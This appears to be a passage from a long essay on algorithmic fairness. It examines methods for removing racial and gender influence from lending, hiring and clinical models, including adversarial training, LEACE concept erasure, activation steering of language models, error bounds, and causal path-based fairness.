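The adjusted feature reveals less about race by itself, but the lender model's inputs together reveal as much as before. The model still receives the other features, from which the adjuster calculates its correction, so a flexible enough model could learn to calculate the same correction, subtract it and recover the original feature. Sharma acknowledges that features can pass the test one by one and still reveal group membership together. He works for Upstart, a lending platform that funded the research and has patents pending on some of the methods, so independent tests would be valuable.

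### Training against an adversary

The bank can also train its network against a second one trained to infer race. This adversarial training often failed to hide attributes in Song and Shmatikov's tests, but it can still make a model's predictions more equal. Zhao and Gordon tested it on US census data in *Inherent Tradeoffs in Learning Fair Representations* (2019). Their model predicted whether people earned at least $50,000 a year, and the adversarial training was meant to hide their sex. The table shows the results as the weight on hiding sex increased.

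| Weight on hiding sex | Overall error | Men's error rate plus women's | Gap in predicted high earners, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 27.5% | 18.9 |
| 0.1 | 15.9% | 27.8% | 19.0 |
| 1 | 16.2% | 28.6% | 11.3 |
| 5 | 16.6% | 29.5% | 3.2 |
| 50 | 20.1% | 36.0% | 2.8 |

Most of the gap disappeared, while overall error rose by less than one percentage point. Raising the weight from 5 to 50 then added 3.5 points of error and barely reduced the gap further. The difference between men's and women's error rates hardly changed, so people of one sex still received less reliable predictions.

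### Erasing a concept from the activations

Concept erasure edits the activations of a finished network so that an attribute can no longer be read from them. A leading method comes from *LEACE* (2023), whose name is short for least-squares concept erasure. It rescales the activations so that they vary equally in every direction, removes the part that correlates with the attribute, and reverses the rescaling:

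r(x) = x − W⁺PW(x − μ)

Here x is the list of activations, μ is its average, W rescales and W⁺ reverses the rescaling. P picks out the directions that correlate with the attribute. If the attribute has two values, there is at most one such direction.

After the edit, the average activations are the same for every group. *LEACE* proves that this is equivalent to no linear classifier being able to predict the attribute with a lower expected loss than a classifier that always gives the same answer. The guarantee covers every convex loss, including the usual training losses for linear classifiers, but it holds exactly only for the data used to fit the edit. Among edits that equalize the averages by multiplying the activations by fixed weights and adding constants, LEACE makes the smallest average squared change.

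Groups with equal averages can still be easy to tell apart. Suppose an activation is 0 for every white applicant, −1 for half of the Black applicants and 1 for the other half. Both groups average 0, so a logistic regression trained to predict race from this number would give it a weight of zero, but a classifier that squares the number would identify every applicant's race.

In *Erasing the Wrong Thing*, He, Li and colleagues (2026) measured how much information survives in practice. They applied LEACE to the activations of four image networks on photos of faces, using 85 pairs of a task and an attribute, such as detecting smiles while hiding high cheekbones. On new faces, linear classifiers recovered the hidden attribute with an average AUC of only 0.54 to 0.55, but small neural networks reached 0.86 to 0.90. The later layers of the bank's network are also non-linear, so they may still use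 race despite the guarantee. *LEACE* conjectures that it is infeasible to block every non-linear classifier without destroying useful information, unless one knows in detail how the data arose.

Even a linear classifier can bring back some of the inequality when it is retrained after erasure. In one test, a linear classifier predicted people's professions from BERT's activations for short biographies. The test measured bias as the typical difference between how often the classifier correctly identified women and men in the same profession. Using LEACE to remove gender from the activations cut this difference from 0.198 to 0.084, while accuracy fell only from 79.3 to 77.3 per cent. Retraining the classifier on the edited activations raised accuracy to 78.1 per cent, but the difference went back up to 0.158.

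This is possible because LEACE equalises averages across everybody, not among people in the same profession. He and colleagues prove that the two goals conflict whenever the attribute and the target are associated. In the town where 80 per cent of Black borrowers and 90 per cent of white borrowers repay, a score that averages 1 for people who repay and 0 for people who default, whatever their race, will average 0.8 for Black borrowers and 0.9 for white borrowers. Once LEACE makes those averages equal, a linear score must either stop separating people who repay from people who default, or differ by race among people with the same outcome, for instance by adding 0.1 for every Black borrower.

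He and colleagues showed the conflict with 19,237 chest X-rays from a hospital in New Zealand. The task was to detect a collapsed lung, and the sensitive attribute was whether the patient had a chest tube, which reveals earlier treatment. They compared LEACE with their own variant, which equalises average activations only among patients with the same diagnosis. The table gives AUCs for one of the networks they tested.

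| What the classifier predicts | No edit | LEACE | Edit within each diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collapsed lung, linear classifier | 0.907 | 0.731 | 0.865 |
| Collapsed lung, neural network | 0.918 | 0.897 | 0.903 |
| Chest tube, among patients with the same diagnosis | 0.870 | 0.771 | 0.767 |

LEACE made the linear classifier much worse at the task, yet the tube remained detectable among patients with the same diagnosis. The variant caused only about a quarter of that loss and hid the tube about as well within each diagnosis. Its advantage depends on a strong association between task and attribute. Across all 85 pairs of face attributes, where most associations were weak, the improvement was not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests.

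The variant also keeps, by design, whatever the diagnosis itself reveals about the tube. If the bank used this variant, average scores would still differ by race in line with the difference in repayment. That might be acceptable to a bank concerned about using race as a stand-in, but it would not satisfy one that wanted equal approval rates.

### Instructions and edits in language models

The easiest remedy is to tell a language model to ignore race. Karvonen and Marks tried four such instructions, ranging from a short legal reminder to a detailed statement of fairness principles. In a simple test with little more than CVs, the gap in interview rates between Black and white candidates stayed at or below about 2 percentage points in four open-weight models. When the prompt also named Meta as the employer and included text from its careers page, the gap in Mistral Small 24B rose to 11 points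 in favour of Black candidates.

Commercial models were just as sensitive to context. The same text about Meta produced gaps of 6 to 9 points in GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash. Asking for reasoning before the decision removed these gaps, but they came back when the prompt limited acceptance to the top 10 per cent of candidates. This last test used Claude 3.5 Sonnet because Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everybody. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the language about diversity on Meta's page caused the gaps, but the gaps persisted after they deleted it.

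Later studies support the finding that instructions are unreliable. *Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) gave five models Japanese CVs and found a preference for women that persisted when the prompt told the models to disregard names and gender. *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (2026) tested 14 models for racial bias. GPT-3.5-turbo, the only model from 2023, favoured white applicants by 2.12 points, whereas the bias in later models tended to favour Black applicants. An instruction written to correct one model's bias could therefore be wrong for its successor.

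Asking models for explanations doesn't reliably help either. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) used anonymised CVs from Singapore that contained subtle social and cultural clues. When models compared candidates directly, asking for brief rationales slightly increased the average disparity between groups, from 0.065 to 0.072.

Karvonen and Marks had much more success editing activations. They averaged each open-weight model's activations over machine-written scenarios about Black people and about white people, and used the difference, after rescaling, as a direction u for race. For every word and at every layer, they then moved the activations v to the midpoint b between the two groups:

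v′ = v − (v·u − b)u

They did the same for gender. Although the directions came from scenarios rather than CVs, the edit reduced the gaps to below 2.5 points in every test, and usually below 1 point. In settings where the models had shown no bias, it changed the average acceptance rate by at most 1.8 points.

The loss of general ability varied between models. On MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, Mistral Small 24B lost 0.1 points, Gemma-2 27B lost 0.5, Gemma-3 27B lost 1.1 and Gemma-3 12B lost 3.7. The choice of the midpoint also mattered, because deleting the directions entirely left the Gemma-3 models unable to give valid answers in preliminary tests.

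The edit also transferred to new prompts far better than Nguyen and Tan's, which failed when an applicant's details appeared as a list. Karvonen and Marks used larger models and edited every layer, but moved activations along only one direction per attribute. Nobody has tested these differences separately, so it's unclear which explains the improvement. Their tests used 111 CVs for IT jobs, compared two racial groups and included no detailed job descriptions. They measured the gap in interview rates between groups, which can be zero even if the edit changes which individuals get interviews.

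Steering has been less effective against dialect bias. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English* (2026) reports that steering reduced one measure of models' preference for standard English by only 7 to 21 per cent, with no sign of damage to unrelated abilities.

A model can also appear less biased simply because it answers fewer questions. Li, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Bias Scores*, found this on BBQ, the benchmark of questions about social groups. When a description doesn't settle the question, the correct answer is "unknown", and BBQ's score is

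bias score = share of questions answered × lean towards the stereotype

On questions the description leaves open, a model that answers half as often gets half the stereotyping score, even if its answers are as stereotyped as before. Steering lowered this score for Qwen2.5-7B in all 11 categories. On questions the description settles, the lean towards the stereotype fell in only eight categories, and for religion it rose from 0.017 to 0.075. In a test of 1,500 of these settled questions, the steered model wrongly switched to "unknown" on 20.8 per cent. Steering made Llama-3.2-3B's answers less stereotyped in all six categories tested, and the model answered about as often as before.

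A hiring model that rejects everybody has no racial gap, so auditors also need to check acceptance rates, as Karvonen and Marks did. They need to test for other side effects directly, too. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (2026) measured 67 behaviours in three models and found that the similarity between two steering directions explained at most 23 per cent of the variation in how much steering one behaviour affected another. Even if the directions for race and competence look unrelated, an auditor can't assume that editing race will leave judgments of competence unchanged.

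### The cost of equal predictions

Suppose the bank wants more than to hide race, and requires its model to predict default for the same share of each group. Zhao and Gordon prove a lower limit on the errors such a model must make. The two groups' error rates must add up to at least the difference between their base rates, the shares of each group who actually default:

Err₀ + Err₁ ≥ |P(Y = 1 | A = 0) − P(Y = 1 | A = 1)|

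Here Y is 1 for default, and A is the group. The proof is by counting. If 40 per cent of a group default and the model predicts default for only 30 per cent, it must be wrong about at least 10 per cent of the group.

If 40 per cent of one group and 20 per cent of another default, a model that predicts default at the same rate for both groups must make errors. If it predicts default for 30 per cent of each group, it must be wrong about at least 10 per cent of each. If it predicts default for 40 per cent, it could be perfect for the first group but must be wrong about at least 20 per cent of the second. At any shared rate, the two groups' error rates add up to at least 20 per cent, so at least one group has an error rate of 10 per cent or more. Overall accuracy can hide this, because if the second group made up only 5 per cent of borrowers, the model that predicts 40 per cent could have an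 overall error rate of 1 per cent.

Allowing the groups' predictions to differ lowers the minimum sum by the difference allowed. If the shares predicted to default may differ by 0.15, the minimum sum falls from 0.2 to 0.05.

The limit is zero when the base rates are equal, and it has no effect on a model whose errors already exceed it. In Zhao and Gordon's census data, 31.0 per cent of men and 11.3 per cent of women were high earners, a difference of 19.7 points. The error rates of their ordinary network already added up to 27.5 per cent, so the theorem did not require the rise to 36 per cent under the strongest adversarial training. That rise may have occurred because the network lost other useful information along with sex.

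Other standards of fairness avoid the limit. *Conditional Learning of Fair Representations* (2019) points out that a perfect predictor satisfies a requirement of equal error rates even when base rates differ. Discrimination-free pricing doesn't require equal average predictions either, since it removes only the inference of the attribute. The theorem also counts any disagreement with the recorded outcome as an error. If that outcome is a past decision influenced by prejudice, disagreeing with it may be an improvement.

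### Blind models trained for equal results

Many methods use a sensitive attribute during training to make results more equal, then withhold it from the finished model. Lipton, Chouldechova and McAuley (2017), in *Does mitigating ML's impact disparity require treatment disparity?*, show that such a model may reorder people by irrelevant features. In their invented hiring data, past employers had considered only work experience. Men averaged 11 years of experience and women 5, and women tended to have longer hair.

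A blind model trained to equalise hiring rates came close by favouring applicants with long hair. It rejected several short-haired women with more than 12 years of experience whom employers would previously have hired. It also accepted some long-haired men whose experience alone would not have been enough.

The same thing happened with real applications to a master's programme in computer science. Women and men were admitted at almost equal rates, so Lipton and colleagues simulated past discrimination by relabelling a quarter of the admitted women as rejected. Features such as country and research interests predicted sex only weakly, with an AUC of 0.59, but the blind model still tended to raise applicants whose applications resembled women's and lower those whose applications resembled men's. Five of the 43 people it newly rejected were women. *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*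 (2020) adds that favouring subfields popular with women, such as human-computer interaction, could steer future applicants away from subfields with few women.

If a flexible model isn't given sex but the remaining features reveal it perfectly, requiring equal results for men and women encourages the model to reconstruct sex from those features. Lipton and colleagues note that developers would also have a reason to add features that predict sex but are irrelevant to the job, because these would make equal results easier to achieve.

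They prove that the most accurate way to reach a given level of equality in acceptance rates is to estimate each person's chance of success using all the information, including sex, and then apply a different cut-off to each group. This method also preserves the ranking within each group. In the admissions data, separate cut-offs made the two sexes' admission rates almost equal, while reducing accuracy by less than 1 per cent compared with the blind model. The blind model could raise women's rate to only 77.6 per cent of men's. However, separate cut-offs openly treat applicants differently by sex, which developers of blind models are trying to avoid.

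## Can instrumental use be separated from prohibited use?

Before a bank can remove the influence of race from its model, it has to decide which kind of influence to remove. Race might affect a score through missed payments, postcode, or an internal variable that works as an estimate of race. Some researchers sort these influences by causal path, and others by what the prediction is for. Those who take a stricter view reject both approaches because discrimination law forbids discrimination even when it is useful. If race partly consists of facts such as where a person lives, it may make no sense to ask how much of a score is due to race.

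### Forbidden paths

The University of California, Berkeley, once admitted a smaller share of women than of men. Kilbertus, Rojas-Carulla and colleagues (2017), in *Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning*, recount that the women had applied to more competitive departments, and that women did slightly better than men once one allowed for this. Their diagram of the case has two paths:

gender → department → admission

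gender → admission

"Avoiding Discrimination through Causal Reasoning" calls department choice a resolving variable if gender influences it in a way that people accept as non-discriminatory. A decision shows unresolved discrimination if any causal path leads from gender to the decision without passing through a resolving variable. This is a sceptical approach, since it treats every path as suspect until someone justifies it. The paper also describes a benevolent approach, which accepts every path except those that pass through a variable someone has labelled a proxy.

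An invented example shows how much the labels matter. Suppose 80 per cent of men apply to engineering and 20 per cent to English, while women do the reverse. Engineering admits 60 per cent of its male applicants and 55 per cent of its female applicants, and English admits 30 per cent of men and 25 per cent of women. The university then admits 54 per cent of men and 31 per cent of women. If each department admitted women at the same rate as men, and women still applied where they do now, 36 per cent of women would get in. So 5 points of the 23-point gap come from how the departments treat women, and the other 18 come from where women apply.

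| Approach | Label on department choice | Forbidden part of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Sceptical | None | 23 points |
| Sceptical | Resolving variable | 5 points |
| Benevolent | Proxy | 18 points |
| Benevolent | None | 0 points |

People can agree on the data and the causal diagram but disagree about which paths are fair. Chiappa and Gillam (2018), in *Path-Specific Counterfactual Fairness*, consider the path from sex to admission through department choice fair. Someone who thinks that schools steer girls away from engineering could reasonably disagree, and admissions records would not settle the disagreement. Nabi and Shpitser (2017), in *Fair Inference on Outcomes*, call the choice of forbidden paths a "domain specific issue". For example, a fitness test that fewer women pass may be fair for construction workers but not for accountants. *Beyond traditional assumptions in fair machine learning*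 (2021) likewise describes labelling paths as fair or unfair as "deliberate judgment calls".

The causal diagram can be as hard to establish as the labels. Kilbertus and colleagues prove that even after someone has chosen the resolving variables, no statistical test of the data alone can in general determine whether the most accurate predictor shows unresolved discrimination. Different causal diagrams can produce identical data, as in the two towns with the same repayment records.

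Still, analysing causal paths can reveal discrimination that simple comparisons miss. Nabi and Shpitser imagine an employer in a state that bans discrimination against people with criminal convictions. The employer hires 5.95 per cent of applicants with a conviction and 5.15 per cent of those without, so it seems not to discriminate against people with convictions. But nearly all the applicants with convictions are men, and the employer strongly prefers men. If convictions were assigned at random, it would hire 3.5 per cent of applicants with one and 12.5 per cent of those without.

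Path-specific fairness requires a decision to stay the same when the attribute changes along the forbidden paths only. If every path is forbidden, it becomes counterfactual fairness, as *Causal Conceptions of Fairness and their Consequences* (2022) points out. To achieve path-specific fairness, Chiappa and Gillam correct the affected inputs instead of discarding them. Suppose an entrance test underrates women by 10 points. Dropping the test would lose its information about each applicant, so their method in effect adds 10 points to each woman's score. The correction requires knowing the applicant's sex, and it gives a man and a woman with the same raw score different corrected scores. It therefore faces the same legal difficulty as separate cut-offs.

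A model may also need a proxy as an input in order to neutralise it. Adapting an example from Kilbertus and colleagues, suppose that postcode P affects spending X by an amount β per unit, and that the bank's score is

Ŷ = λ₁P + λ₂X

A change of postcode then alters the score by λ₁ + λ₂β, which is zero only if λ₁ = −λ₂β. Deleting postcode sets λ₁ to zero but leaves the effect through spending. The fair model uses postcode to subtract that effect. A search for proxies that examined only the postcode term would flag it, even though that term removes the proxy's influence.

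### Permitted purposes

The same inference can also be acceptable for one purpose and not for another. A doctor may use the genetic information that the life insurer in the support-group example must ignore, and a European bank may process ethnicity data to test for bias but not to set a customer's credit limit. Medicine is the best test of this approach because doctors have used race openly. According to *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* (2026), at least 42 clinical calculators take race or ethnicity as an input.

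The most contested calculator estimates how well a patient's kidneys filter blood. Because this is hard to measure, doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product from muscle. The first widely used equation, from 1999, gave Black patients a higher estimate than others with the same creatinine, age and sex. *A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* traces this to the claim, which it calls a misconception, that Black people have more muscle on average. In 2021 a task force of US kidney organisations recommended an equation without race.

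Critics of the race term had worried that high estimates delayed treatment and transplants for Black patients. But low estimates can also harm patients, because doctors withhold some drugs from people with weak kidneys. *Using Measures of Race to Make Clinical Predictions* (Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, 2022) cites evidence that the race term had helped more Black patients get metformin, a diabetes drug. *Update on the Assessment of GFR in Patients with Cancer* describes a simulation with 340 Black patients in cancer trials. Removing race from the 2009 equation raised the number who would be ineligible for a drug or need a different dose by 61 to 163 per cent, depending on the drug. Doctors use the same estimate for several decisions, so a change that helps a patient reach the transplant list may also reduce that patient's chemotherapy.

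In *Patient-Centered Appraisal of Race-Free Clinical Risk Assessment*, the economist Charles Manski (2021) makes the general case for keeping race in clinical risk assessment. He assumes that doctors aim to do the best for each patient and have accurate risk estimates. Suppose a treatment is worth having when the risk of disease exceeds 10 per cent, and that among patients who are otherwise alike, the risk is 14 per cent for Black patients and 4 per cent for white ones. If the two groups are the same size, the race-free estimate is 9 per cent for everybody, so nobody is treated and Black patients miss a treatment that would benefit them. If the risks were 16 and 6 per cent, the race-free estimate would be 11 per cent, and white patients would get a treatment that does them more harm than good.

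On this reasoning, it doesn't matter whether race is biological or social, or whether it causes the disease, as long as it improves the prediction. Manski concludes that race-free assessment would harm patients of all races, but the mathematics shows only that leaving race out can't improve average well-being and reduces it when doing so changes the best decision. Leaving race out doesn't harm a group whose treatment stays the same.

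*A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (Coots, Saghafian and colleagues, 2025) compared standard risk models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer with race-free versions made by averaging over race. Between 95 and 98 per cent of people got the same recommendation from both. If an appropriate treatment is worth 1 unit before costs, using race to predict heart disease added about 2 units per 10,000 people, compared with 388 from using the race-free model instead of treating nobody. The gain from using race was small because the people whose recommendation changed were close to the threshold, where treatment does about as much harm as good.

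Both analyses assume that the models that include race are accurate, but they may not be for a new population. *Disentangling Proxies of Demographic Adjustments in Clinical Equations* (2025) tested equations for lung function that already included height. Adding race cut the average error for Asian people by 48.3 per cent in a British database but raised it by 1.8 per cent in a US survey. For Hispanic people, whom the equations had to class as "other", adding race raised the error by 22.1 per cent. A later paper by Manski, Mullahy and Venkataramani, *Prediction with Differential Covariate Classification*, found that predictions can become very uncertain when different sources classify people's race differently.

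Doctors had raised this problem before. In The EDU Ledger's *A New Paper Defends the Use of Race in Medicine*, David Jones of Harvard asks how a calculator should classify Barack Obama, who has a white mother and no West African ancestry. Jessica Cerdeña of the University of Connecticut asks whether doctors should judge a patient's race by eye or ask the patient. Both argue that using race in medicine lends legitimacy to the idea of race. Manski replies that better data on genes and environments will eventually make race unnecessary, perhaps in 20 years. In *Healing the past, reimagining the present, investing in the future*, Briggs (2022), another health economist, accepts that good decisions generally need every useful variable but denies that race is just another variable. Briggs argues that race stands in for many other variables, often social ones, and that medicine's use of it may be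 biased.

Recent studies don't consistently favor either side. *Impact of Adopting the Race/Ethnicity-Free 2021 CKD-EPI Equation on Cardiovascular Risk Stratification* found that in Amsterdam the new kidney equation led to more diagnoses of kidney disease in people of African descent but was no more accurate overall. The new equation barely changed the heart-risk categories of the study's participants, who numbered 21,617 according to a commentary by Mensah (2026), *Race-Free Equations and Cardiovascular Risk Assessment*. By contrast, *Three-year cardiovascular risk prediction among people who use cocaine or methamphetamine* kept race in its model because without it the model would have underestimated a typical Black patient's risk by about 3 percentage points.

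Manski knew of no research on how many patients object to the use of race. Diao, Movva and colleagues have since surveyed 1,750 US adults for *Public Opinion on Use of Race in Clinical Algorithms* (2025). About 80 per cent wanted their doctor to use all available information, including race, and 20 per cent wanted race left out. The share who wanted it left out was higher among Black respondents (about 29 per cent) and Hispanic respondents (30 per cent). For a cancer-risk algorithm, more people were uncomfortable with the use of postcode (22 per cent) or income (39 per cent) than race (9 per cent), so replacing race with social data may not win more trust. Eight per cent were uncomfortable if the doctor explained the use of race, compared with 31 per cent if the doctor used it without asking. The survey didn't ask how much accuracy people would give up to reduce disparities, which *What is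 the general Welfare?* (2025) lists as unknown.

Leaving race out doesn't avoid moral judgments either. Lung-function equations predict how much air a healthy person should be able to breathe out, and Black people's measurements are lower on average than white people's. Using a separate standard for each race treats this gap as normal, which could hide damage from pollution or poverty. Applying a standard based on white patients to everyone treats the whole gap as a deficit. *What Medicine Taught Us About Fairness and What It Missed* calculates that the newer race-averaged equations behave as if social conditions caused 62 per cent of the gap. A hospital that adopts one of these equations in effect labels some causes of the gap as harmful and others as harmless.

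The purpose of a prediction also depends on its target. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* suggests that race may be better suited to checking such models for bias than to making predictions. Admission is partly a clinician's decision, so race may help a model predict clinicians' habits instead of patients' needs. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* recommends that researchers specify the role of race in each use, for example whether it indicates exposure to a hazard or is used only to monitor equity.

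Scarcity is the main difficulty for separation by purpose. In ordinary diagnosis, an accurate prediction benefits the patient it concerns. When patients compete for treatment, a more accurate prediction about one can deprive another of a place. Coots and colleagues found that race is most useful in this situation. If only people with a heart risk above 12 per cent could get statins, using race would add about 80 units per 10,000 Black patients. Healthcare Economist (2023) summarises the work of the economist Anirban Basu, who supports using race in diagnosis but warns that it can compromise equal opportunity in some models that allocate resources. Lending resembles rationing more than diagnosis, because an applicant with a low score does not benefit from the bank's accuracy. Separation by purpose could therefore justify the bank's probe for race, but it does little to justify including race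 as a variable in the score.

### Usefulness as no defence

The stricter view starts from Hellman's observation that the law also restricts rational discrimination. If a ban on using race made an exception whenever race improved a forecast, it would apply only where a profit-seeking lender had no reason to break it. The employer in *Manhart* lost even though its prediction was accurate. Almost any firm that discriminates rationally could describe race as a means to an innocent end, so calling the use instrumental can't be a defence.

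This view doesn't require an absolute ban. Hellman considers a minimum driving age of 16 clearly permissible, for example, even though it treats people differently by age. Under this view, a doctor might justify using race by pointing to the patient's own benefit or consent, but a bank that could point only to better predictions would have no comparable argument.

Manski puts the opposite challenge to supporters of race-free medicine. He asks why society should accept predictions from other characteristics but not from race, and why the benefit of leaving race out exceeds the harm to patient care. Supporters of the stricter view need to answer similar questions about lending. Hellman's account of demeaning treatment is one answer, though it is hard to apply to a variable that nobody knew about.

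The stricter view also needs a definition of using race. By the weighting identity, an accurate model's predictions can be the same as if it had inferred race, even if it never computes an estimate of race. If that alone counted as use, the view would rule out many accurate models with no variable for race. The view is more workable if it forbids only the inference, which Lindholm and colleagues' pricing method removes. A lender could adopt that method without claiming that its earlier use of race was innocent.

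### Whether race can be isolated

All these proposals assume that race is distinct from its effects. Mossé and colleagues examine an objection to this assumption from Lily Hu and Issa Kohler-Hausmann. In a causal diagram, each variable must be modular, meaning that one can change it without directly changing the others. An object's colour and shade fail this requirement, because nobody can turn a crimson object blue and leave it crimson. It therefore makes no sense to draw an arrow from the object's colour to its shade.

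According to the objection, race is related to many of its supposed effects in the same way. If race is socially constructed, then having a name such as Jamal, or having attended Howard University, may be part of being Black. An experiment that changes race but keeps these facts fixed would then change only part of race, and would also change what those facts mean socially. Choice of department may likewise be partly a component of gender. If so, the university in the admissions example could no longer attribute 18 points of the gap to a path from gender through department. The objection applies to every method that sorts paths, and to every experiment meant to change race alone.

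Some defenders of causal models reply that signals of race, such as names, cause discrimination, and that one can change a signal separately. Mossé and colleagues think this reply abandons the idea behind the objection, because it treats every name, degree and neighbourhood only as a sign of race, not as part of it.

Their own reply uses two causal models at different levels of detail. They imagine a bird trained to peck at anything red. One model describes how exact shades affect pecking, and a simpler one describes the effect of broad colours. An alignment links the two by mapping crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. The alignment is causally consistent if intervening on the shade gives the same result as intervening on the corresponding colour. Each model is modular by itself, and neither requires changing colour and shade independently.

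Race can then be a high-level summary of details such as appearance, ancestry, name, education and neighbourhood. Race causes a rejection if changing these details enough to change the person's race would change the decision. This is an answer to the claim that causal models of discrimination are impossible, but two demanding conditions must still be met.

One is that different ways of changing race must have similar effects. Replacing "Greg" with "Jamal" or "Harvard" with "Howard" on a CV changes the applicant's likely race, but employers may react differently to each change. For Mossé and colleagues, whether race is consistent enough to work as a cause is largely an empirical question. It apparently isn't in at least one language model. In Nguyen and Tan's admissions test, Gemma favoured white names but disfavoured applicants described as white, so an average of the two effects would describe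 neither.

The other condition is that someone must choose which details to hold fixed. In *Bostock* (2020), the US Supreme Court considered an employer who had fired a gay man. The majority compared him with a woman attracted to men, who would have kept her job, and found sex discrimination. The dissenters compared him with a woman attracted to women, who would also have lost her job. Mossé and colleagues conclude that such choices are partly moral. Their framework makes the choices explicit, but the university must still judge whether department choice excuses the gap.

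They also distinguish changing a person's race from changing what race involves in a society. The first question is whether a Black applicant from Eastside would have got the loan if they had been white. The second is whether they would have got it if being Black had no connection with living in Eastside. Swapping activations between applicants is relevant to the first question but can't answer the second, which concerns a different society and probably different training data.

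### What separation would require of a network

Suppose the bank accepts that some uses of race are legitimate, and a person has judged which ones, as the oracle does in Datta and colleagues' method. To enforce that judgment inside the network, the bank would need separate components for the permitted and forbidden influences of race.

Ordinary training gives a network no reason to separate the influences, and the bank would get the same model in either of the two towns. To separate them, the bank would need outside information, either data on race or knowledge of the causes involved. It could then build the separation into the model's design, as Lindholm and colleagues did with their multi-task network.

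The components would also have to be stable across tasks. A hospital might want its network to use an estimate of race when interpreting a scan but not when ranking patients for a scarce treatment. Engineers would have to find the same component in both tasks and switch it off in one. Language models reuse some race-linked neurons across very different texts, but in Gemma, swaps between individual applicants transferred poorly between admissions and hiring. An edit tested on one task may therefore miss the relevant component in another.

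Finally, engineers would have to be able to edit one component without changing others. To test for causal consistency, they could take the supposed race component from applications that reveal race through a name, a university or an explicit statement, and insert each version into the same application. The decision should change by about the same amount each time, while the network's estimates of income and qualifications stay the same. If the results depend on the source, the component mixes race with other information, and removing it may also remove something legitimate.

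Karvonen and Marks came close to editing race alone, but their edit was meant to remove all of race's influence. An edit that distinguished between paths would have to stop the network from treating postcode as a sign of race while still letting it use what postcode indicates about local jobs.
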